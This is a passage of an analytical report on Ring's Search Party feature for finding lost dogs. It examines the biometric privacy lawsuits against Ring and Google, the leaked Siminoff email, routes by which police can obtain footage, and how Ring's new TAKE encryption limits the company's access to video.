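Amazon and Ring asked the court in September to dismiss the case. *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026) reports two of their arguments: that the plaintiffs haven't shown that Ring processed their faces, and can't use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers never authorized.

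The first argument may work, but someone on the sidewalk can't tell whether a camera has Familiar Faces on, which only Ring and the camera's owner would know. Plaintiffs in a similar case against Google, over its Nest cameras, admit that they "cannot identify which devices scanned them" and blame Google's design. The second argument is stronger because Ring doesn't offer the feature in Illinois, Texas, Portland or Quebec, and Illinois and Texas have laws written specifically for biometric data. The plaintiffs suing Ring have to rely on more general laws on privacy, negligence and computer crime.

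As of November 4, no court had certified a class or found either company liable, according to SmarterArticles. The latest known step in the Ring case is the request for dismissal. A California judge has combined three lawsuits against Google into one, and Google's response was due on December 1. These cases can be expensive. Google paid Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims that included face recognition on Nest cameras, according to EFF.

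None of the plaintiffs is suing over Search Party, but the result could affect what Ring does with it. If bystanders win a right to be asked, Ring could hardly run a face search across a neighborhood, because it has no way to ask everyone who walks past. If Amazon wins, one obstacle to a face search becomes smaller. Either result would leave a search by clothing largely unaffected, as would most of the biometric laws EFF lists, including Maryland's, which EFF says essentially bars companies from collecting biometric data from bystanders.

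Legislators have not yet closed that gap. In *The “Search Party” Backfire*, Stromberg describes a Minnesota bill to ban "reverse" searches, in which the government makes a technology company hand over data on every device in an area or everyone who searched for a certain term. She presents the bill as part of the response to the advertisement, though she cites it as a bill from the 2025 session. As she describes it, the bill would restrict the government but would not stop Ring from adding a search for people.

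### The leaked email

The best-known evidence about Ring's intentions is an email that Siminoff sent to all its employees in early October 2025, shortly after he presented Search Party and about a month before it launched. He wrote that "the foundation we created with Search Party, first for finding dogs," would become one of Ring's most important pieces of technology for achieving its mission. He added that employees could now see "a future where we are able to zero out crime in neighborhoods." 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs* first reported the email in February 2026. Ring confirmed the email was genuine, according to heise online's *Reduce crime to zero*.

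The email shows that Siminoff saw the dog search as the first use of something larger. By using the word "foundation," the head of the company came very close to making the critics' own argument. The mission he referred to was clearly reducing crime in neighborhoods, which is how he described it when Amazon bought Ring in 2018. In another email, Engadget reports, he suggested that Community Requests could have helped catch the killer of Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist. A version of Search Party that reduced crime would have to look for something other than dogs, most likely people or their cars.

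But the passages reporters have quoted don't mention a product, a date or a search for people, and Siminoff wrote that there were "so many things to do to get there". Engadget cautioned that the email didn't necessarily indicate a plan. Founders often write to their staff in this style. Some of the firmer wording came from 404 Media, which wrote that Search Party or features like it "would be expanded" to zero out crime. Krishnamoorthi then used nearly the same words in his letter to describe what Siminoff had reportedly told employees.

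Ring gave its fullest reply in TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*. A spokesperson said that Siminoff had been speaking broadly about the "long-term potential of customer-controlled features and technologies working together", that no single feature was designed to zero out crime, and that Search Party used detection technology built specifically for dogs. The spokesperson added that Siminoff writes such emails knowing they may leak, which makes a secret plan less likely but also suggests that he didn't expect the public to mind.

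Ring's reply is weak because EFF worried that Ring would combine two features, not that one would do everything, and "features and technologies working together" describes that combination rather well. Engadget noticed that Ring also said nothing about the future. Android Authority's *Ring pushes back after 'zero out crime' email sparks privacy fears* (2026) opens by saying Ring insists Search Party "isn't going to expand into human surveillance", but the statements it reports contain no such promise. The article also says that Ring almost certainly had no plans for mass surveillance any time soon, but would be unlikely to announce them if it did.

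### What Krishnamoorthi asked Ring to disclose

Internal records would resolve more of this question than the email can. Krishnamoorthi gave Ring two weeks, until March 12, 2026, to answer seven requests. In most of them, he asked Ring to explain how its devices collect, classify and track recordings, what personal information it stores and whether it trains AI on that information, who can get footage and on what legal basis, what it shared with Flock, and how it responds to federal and state agencies.

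The fourth request, for internal records on using Ring's doorbells to identify individuals, is central to this question because it covers efforts to prevent or respond to crime. The records should document any project, budget or even meeting that came from Siminoff's email, and if the email led to nothing, Ring could easily show that.

Neither Ring nor Krishnamoorthi appears to have published a reply from the company, though Ring may have answered privately. As the senior Democrat on a House subcommittee with a Republican chairman, Krishnamoorthi could ask for the documents but couldn't on his own compel Ring to produce them. Companies often resist handing over internal communications whatever they contain, so Ring's public silence is not evidence of a hidden project.

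### A search for missing people

Siminoff told Pogue in February 2026 that he could see the sense in a search for people named in Silver Alerts, the public notices issued when an older person or someone with dementia is missing. He mentioned Minnesota, where the cold can make getting lost dangerous. Pogue writes that Siminoff had toyed with the idea for missing children too. It would work like the dog search, with camera owners choosing whether to send a clip to the family. "But we are not at all actively working on it," Siminoff said. He said the first step would be to think about "unintended consequences".

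Ring's chief described a search for people, so his remark is better evidence than the email that he has considered one. It is also evidence that Ring wasn't building one in February, if he was telling the truth. The remark doesn't rule out work on other searches, such as one for burglars, and he made it during a week of interviews meant to calm people down.

The case for such a search is stronger than the case for finding dogs. A person with dementia may die of exposure within hours, and can't always tell a stranger where home is. Pogue puts the number of Silver Alerts at about 2,500 a year, or roughly seven a day nationwide, so any one camera would rarely take part. The police or another public agency usually has to approve the alert, so it would be difficult for a violent man to report a partner who has left him as missing and use the search to find her. He might manage it under the rules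 for dogs, which let anyone with a free account post.

But to search for missing people, Ring would have to build nearly everything in the table above. It could do so without face recognition, because a Silver Alert often describes the person's clothing as well as including a photo. Once the search existed, only a rule about who may start one would keep it from being used to look for suspects. People who trust Ring and the authorities to keep that rule could reasonably support the idea. Those who don't would have to oppose its most beneficial use, which is hard to defend in public. That is probably why a search for people would begin with missing people, if it ever began.

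### Expansion since the launch

By early December 2026, Ring had expanded Search Party to Britain but had not announced a version that searches for missing people or anyone else. Familiar Faces remains available, although Markey has twice asked Amazon to stop it.

Fourteen months without a search for people is some evidence that Siminoff's email did not describe a project already under way. It is weaker evidence about what Ring will do in the next few years. The reaction in February showed Ring that announcing such a search might hurt the company, which is a reason either to drop the idea or to delay it.

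## Who else can get the footage: police requests and encryption

Police can already get video from Ring cameras without a feature that searches for people. They can ask camera owners to volunteer it, serve Ring with a legal order, or ask Ring for it in an emergency. Search Party is not formally part of any of these processes, but Ring may hold records of Search Party matches that police could demand. In September 2026, Ring began introducing a new form of encryption that should greatly reduce how much video the company can open. The encryption won't affect what owners choose to hand over.

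### Asking the owners

Police once emailed Neighbors users directly to ask for video, which raised concerns that they were bypassing warrants. Ring responded with a tool called Request for Assistance, according to Vantine in the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology. By 2019 Ring had partnerships with hundreds of police departments and gave agencies talking points and press release templates, according to Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*. Ring closed Request for Assistance in January 2024, which EFF (2024) called "a step in the right direction" after "years of cozy relationships with police".

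Its replacement is Community Requests, which Ring runs with Axon. According to Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests*, an investigator submits details of the incident, the period of interest, a map of the area and a case code. Ring posts the request in Neighbors and notifies camera owners in the area by phone and email. Owners have 60 days to send clips. They can also ignore the request, and the police don't learn who ignored it.

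When an owner shares video in response to a police request, Ring automatically gives the police the owner's home address and account email address too. The video goes to Axon Evidence, a storage system where the requesting agency controls access, and the owner can't withdraw it later.

Only local agencies, such as city and county police and fire departments, can file requests, and only for their own investigations. That rule should stop a police department from requesting footage on behalf of federal immigration officers, but it doesn't control what the department does with a clip afterward.

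Ring says it keeps Search Party footage out of Community Requests, and its instructions for Community Requests don't mention the dog search. They do recommend that owners who want to help search their own recordings by typing a description, such as "blue sedan" or "person with a package", which Ring's software uses to find matching clips. Ring therefore already helps owners look for people in response to police requests, though each search covers only one household's recordings.

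In Community Requests, the camera owner reads the request and starts the search, whereas Search Party's software searches first and contacts the owner only if it finds a match.

### The canceled partnership with Flock

Ring had also planned to run Community Requests with Flock Safety, which makes license plate readers. The companies announced the partnership, which was unrelated to Search Party, in October 2025. Police who used Flock's software would have been able to post requests, and Flock would have handled the clips that owners sent in reply.

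Ring and Flock canceled their planned integration on February 12, 2026, before it went live, so no owner sent a clip to the police through it. Ring said the work would take more time and resources than it had expected. Flock described the decision as mutual and said it would let each company serve its own customers best.

Critics attributed the cancellation to public anger. *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, cites "enormous backlash", including the outcry over the Super Bowl advertisement. The timing supports this view, since the companies had kept to the plan for about four months and dropped it four days after the game. Ring's explanation could still be true, if incomplete, because a project becomes more expensive when customers return their cameras over it.

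The same page describes the partnership as having made "every doorbell and porch a tool of ICE surveillance". That overstates it, because police would have received only clips that owners chose to send. The more realistic danger was that a department would pass those clips on to ICE.

That danger remains even though the partnership ended, because Axon still runs Community Requests. Fight for the Future also objects to Axon, citing its ties to the US border agency. Border officers could get clips that owners sent to a local department if the department shared them, whichever company stored the files, but Axon's ties to the agency aren't evidence that officers can open those clips themselves.

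### Legal orders

When police go to Ring instead of the owner, they need a search warrant approved by a judge to get saved video, which Ring classifies as "content" in its guidelines for law enforcement. In response to a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval, Ring will provide only "non-content" information, such as the owner's name, address, billing details and some records of how the owner uses the service.

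Ring says it notifies the owner before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids notice or Ring sees clear signs of illegal conduct involving its products. Police can also ask Ring to preserve records for 90 days while they seek an order, and can extend that once by another 90 days. In its *Law Enforcement Information Requests*, Ring reports the type and number of demands it processes.

Police don't need Search Party to get footage from Ring. They identify a camera by its hardware number, or by the owner's name or address, and Ring looks for the video. The dog search makes no extra recordings that police could demand. But Ring only has video to give police if the owner has a subscription. The dog search also requires one, so police with a warrant could get footage from any camera that takes part.

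Search Party may create a new kind of record, since Ring must keep the details of each match at least long enough to send the alert. A full record would link a lost dog post to a camera, a clip and a time. Ring hasn't said how long it keeps these details, and its police guidelines don't mention them.

If Ring keeps records of Search Party matches, police could ask for them, but it's unclear what kind of legal order they would need. Ring might treat a match as a record of service use, which it gives out under a subpoena. A match seems closer to "content", since it reveals something about what the camera filmed. Ring defines content as the data files in a user's account, "such as videos", which leaves unclear whether a match is included.

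Match records would interest the police only in unusual cases, because they exist only for dogs that look like one reported missing. The most obvious case is the theft of a dog, when matches from several cameras might show the thief's route even if none of the camera owners had answered their alerts. Ring says it would object to a subpoena for the location of every Ring device in a city, so it would probably also resist a demand for every match in a city. Ring would have more trouble arguing that a request about one dog on one afternoon is too broad.

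### Emergencies

Vantine explains that US law lets a company give customers' records to the police without a warrant or the customer's consent if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Ring reserves the right to do this. It normally tells the owner afterward, but may choose not to if it thinks notice would be dangerous or counterproductive.

ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, reports that Ring gave police video in this way 11 times. That count dates from 2022 and is very low for a company with millions of cameras. EFF is more concerned about who decides than about the number, and it is "deeply skeptical" that either the police or Ring can judge what counts as an emergency.

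Search Party isn't part of Ring's emergency procedure, but it could matter if, for example, a man with dementia walks out with his dog and doesn't come back. His daughter posts the dog as lost, and Search Party finds a match on a camera half a mile away, but the camera's owner is asleep. The police could learn from Ring's match record which camera to ask about, and the emergency exception would let Ring give them the clip. Most people would want that, but a search for a dog would then have led the police to a person, using video that the camera's owner never agreed to share.

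### The 2023 case over staff access

For years, Ring's own staff were the people best placed to watch customers' video without permission. In a 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission described an employee who had viewed thousands of recordings from women's cameras, including cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. The commission also accused Ring of using customers' videos to train its software without their consent.

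Under the $5.8 million settlement, Ring agreed to set up a privacy and security program, according to *Ring TAKE encryption* (Folgner, 2026) on the technology blog Fresh From Cache. It also had to delete software models it had developed from videos its staff had reviewed unlawfully. Ring said it had dealt with the problems years before the investigation.

All this happened long before Search Party and involved people watching video, which the dog search doesn't require. But the case showed that customers could be wrong for a long time about what happens on Ring's servers and have no way to find out.

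Ring now says that strong controls restrict employees' access to stored video. Its research staff may still view a small number of recordings to improve its products, including ones that customers have posted publicly in Neighbors. Clips shared through Search Party appear in Neighbors, so research staff can presumably view those too.

### Three levels of encryption

Encryption scrambles a video so that only someone with the right key can watch it. Who holds that key, and for how long, determines what Ring can do with a clip and what it can give the police.

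Under Ring's older default, video is encrypted on its way to the cloud and in storage, but Ring's systems have the keys and never delete them. The encryption protects against a thief who intercepts or copies the files, but Ring can still open any saved clip for a feature such as Video Search or to comply with a warrant. Owners can store clips for up to 180 days, and Ring can read them throughout.

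Ring has offered end-to-end encryption as an option since 2021. The owner's phones, tablets and browsers hold the keys, so Ring can't open the files it stores. Owners can turn the option on for some cameras and not others.

With end-to-end encryption on, Ring's cloud can't analyze the video, so owners lose Video Search, written descriptions of clips and the alerts that depend on the cloud. They also can't give a partner or housemate shared access to the camera. The first version disabled many more features, including round-the-clock recording and live viewing on several phones at once, according to Ring's *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*. Ring has since replaced it with a version that keeps recording, playback and live view. Some older cameras can't use end-to-end encryption.

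Ring doesn't list Search Party among the features that end-to-end encryption disables, in either version, but encryption almost certainly disables it too. If the matching runs on Ring's servers, as most of the evidence suggests, the software can't search encrypted clips for a dog because it can't decrypt them.

**TAKE.** Ring announced Throw Away the Key Encryption in August 2026 as its future default. It lets Ring's cloud analyze each clip for a day and is then meant to lock Ring out. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), a technical whitepaper, describes the process:

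1. The camera encrypts its video with a key that changes every five minutes, which makes 288 keys a day. Older cameras can't do this themselves, so Ring encrypts their video when it reaches the cloud.
2. The owner's devices can work out each key, and so can a program in Ring's cloud. That program runs in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a server that Ring's staff can't log into.
3. When a feature on the owner's account needs a clip, the enclave releases the key for those five minutes. The feature's own software unlocks the clip, analyzes it and erases the key from its memory.
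4. Once a key is 24 hours old, Ring destroys its means of working it out again.
5. If the owner plays the clip a week later, the app works out the key on the phone. It also lends the key to Ring for as long as Ring needs to prepare the video for playback.

The destruction in step 4 relies on a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Ring's enclave holds a secret from which it calculates the video keys. To move forward in time, it computes

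new secret = F(old secret)

and overwrites the old secret with the new one. It can still work out keys for later video, but getting back to the earlier keys would mean reversing F. Ring says it keeps no backups of the database, so no old copy of the secret should survive elsewhere.

Ring can't fetch a key from an owner's phone. The app sends one only when the owner does something that requires it, such as playing or sharing a clip. The app may send a key that opens a longer period than the clip, so that the owner can skip through the recording. Ring says it discards these keys when the processing ends.

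### What TAKE means for a dog search

Ring doesn't mention Search Party in the whitepaper. It lists Smart Alerts, Video Search, written descriptions and "other cloud-based analysis" as examples of features that can use the keys. A feature must be "active on your account" to use them. Search Party is active unless the owner has switched it off, so it presumably gets the keys without Ring asking anyone. TAKE limits how long Ring stays able to open a clip, but doesn't change Search Party's default setting.

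Ring mentions the dog search on its privacy page, which it rewrote to include TAKE. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' policies, Ring now groups "Search Party for Dogs" with Fire Watch and other "video-sharing features" and tells owners that they decide whom to share with. That assurance doesn't explain how the search will work once Ring starts deleting keys.

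For most lost dogs, the 24-hour limit should make little difference. An owner who notices within an hour or two can start a search while Ring still has the keys to every relevant clip, and Ring has a day to check each new clip. The limit matters if the owner starts late. Truffle, the Labrador from Bakersfield, was missing for about 36 hours. If his owner had started a search only at the end of that time, Ring could have opened clips from the last 24 hours but not from the first 12, when Truffle may have been closest to home.

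Whether a search could still cover those 12 hours depends on what Ring keeps after analyzing a clip. If the software made its list of numbers for each dog while the clip was new, and Ring stored that list, the software could later compare it with the missing dog's photo without opening the video. Ring would then alert the camera's owner, whose phone still has the key to the clip.

Ring seems to do something like this for Video Search. The privacy page that describes the 24-hour limit also advertises searches through up to 180 days of recordings. Either the owner's app sends Ring the keys to months of video for each search or, more plausibly, Ring keeps the lists of numbers it made when the clips were new. Ring already stores billions of such lists, though Search Party would need its own for telling dogs apart.

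Ring says in the whitepaper that unlocked content does not leave the feature's software "in unencrypted form", but it doesn't say whether content includes data derived from a video, such as a list of numbers or a written description, or when it deletes that data. If Ring keeps those lists of numbers for dogs, TAKE may not shorten the period that a search can cover. Otherwise, Search Party can look back only a day, unless an owner's app supplies older keys. Ring says the app does that only after the owner chooses to do something, and leaving a default switched on hardly counts as such a choice.

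### What police could still get

| | Older default | TAKE | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can unlock saved video | The owner, shared users and Ring | The owner and shared users, plus Ring for 24 hours | The owner |
| Can Ring's cloud analyze new clips? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it open clips more than a day old? | Yes | Only if the owner's app sends a key | No |
| What Ring says it can give police | Video, with a warrant | Locked video files and non-video information | Locked video files and non-video information |
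| Can police see clips posted in Neighbors? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row combines two statements. Ring says on its privacy page that when an owner uses TAKE or end-to-end encryption, it "can only provide non-video information, such as basic subscriber information". A spokesperson told Gizmodo that Ring would also hand over the encrypted video files. Police can't watch the files without a key, but they could keep them and try to get the key from the owner, with a warrant for the owner's phone if necessary.

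For video less than a day old, Ring's statement is stronger than its whitepaper supports. Ring's systems can open that video, and do so whenever a feature needs it. Only access rules prevent Ring from opening it for the police. These rules restrict the keys to approved software, which can use them only for the owner's features. Ring acknowledges the difference when it writes that after 24 hours, "prevention shifts from access control to cryptography".

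Ring writes the access rules and decides which software to approve, so a court might order it to approve a version that releases a clip to the police. In 2016, the FBI sought similar help from Apple to get into an iPhone, but it dropped the case after finding another way to unlock it, so the courts never settled the question. Fight for the Future says that under TAKE there is still a period in which police can request footage, which is a fair reading of the design even if Ring intends to refuse.

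The phrase "non-video information" is also broad. It could cover match records, written descriptions of footage, and the time a camera started recording, which Ring stores alongside the encrypted file. A description that mentioned a woman in a red coat walking a husky might give a detective nearly as much information as the clip. Ring gives basic subscriber information as an example of what it can provide and doesn't list the rest.

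TAKE also stops protecting a clip once the owner shares it. Ring says in a footnote to the whitepaper that the design doesn't cover videos shared through links, Neighbors or its video donation tool. In Search Party, the encryption therefore protects clips in which the software found nothing and matches the owner ignored, but not a clip the owner shares to help find the dog.

### The rollout, and what outsiders make of it

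Ring began introducing TAKE in September 2026. Amazon says it will become the default for all Ring customers worldwide when the rollout is complete, but has given no date. Owners have to wait until Ring tells them they are eligible. Ring says some features will not work with TAKE until later in the rollout, and has not said whether Search Party already works with it.

Recordings an owner already has keep their original encryption after the switch. Someone who stores video for 180 days and moved to TAKE on October 1, 2026 would still have clips that Ring can open until the end of March 2027. The same is true of someone who turns on end-to-end encryption to keep a camera out of dog searches. Deleting the old clips would end Ring's access to them sooner.

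Fight for the Future calls TAKE "a big security improvement" and a victory for the people who had campaigned against Ring's practices. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are much less enthusiastic in *Cold TAKE*, an article for EFF. They concede that it might add a "speed bump" for anyone trying to get the video, but say it falls well short of the privacy people should demand from a home camera. The two groups disagree less than these statements suggest, because Fight for the Future is comparing TAKE with the older default and also wants Ring to make end-to-end encryption the default.

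Folgner, a longtime skeptic of Ring, thinks the company has made a real concession, because it can easily change a policy but can't recover a destroyed key. He also points out that the whitepaper contains no independent audit. TAKE builds on a public standard for encrypting group messages, which anyone can examine for flaws, but Ring designed the deletion process and the access rules itself, and the enclave is a product of Amazon's own cloud business. An owner can check in the app which devices have joined a camera's encryption group, but nobody outside Ring can check that it has deleted a key.

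Step 3 of the process also has a weakness. The enclave protects the keys, but the features run outside it, so the software that analyzes a clip briefly has both the key and the decrypted video. Ring says it is exploring ways to move that work into enclaves too. Until it does, a feature is a better target than the enclave for an intruder or a dishonest employee.

Critics mainly want Ring to make end-to-end encryption the default, which would be hard to reconcile with Search Party. Ring's cloud could no longer look for dogs on most cameras, and the search would shrink to owners who had chosen weaker encryption. Ring could avoid that by moving the matching onto the camera or the owner's phone, which would receive the missing dog's photo and compare it with clips that Ring can't open. Researchers have already matched animals on small, low-power devices, so this is plausible. On-device matching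 would probably drain batteries and leave out older cameras, but it would also give Siminoff a much better basis for saying that each house is its own node.
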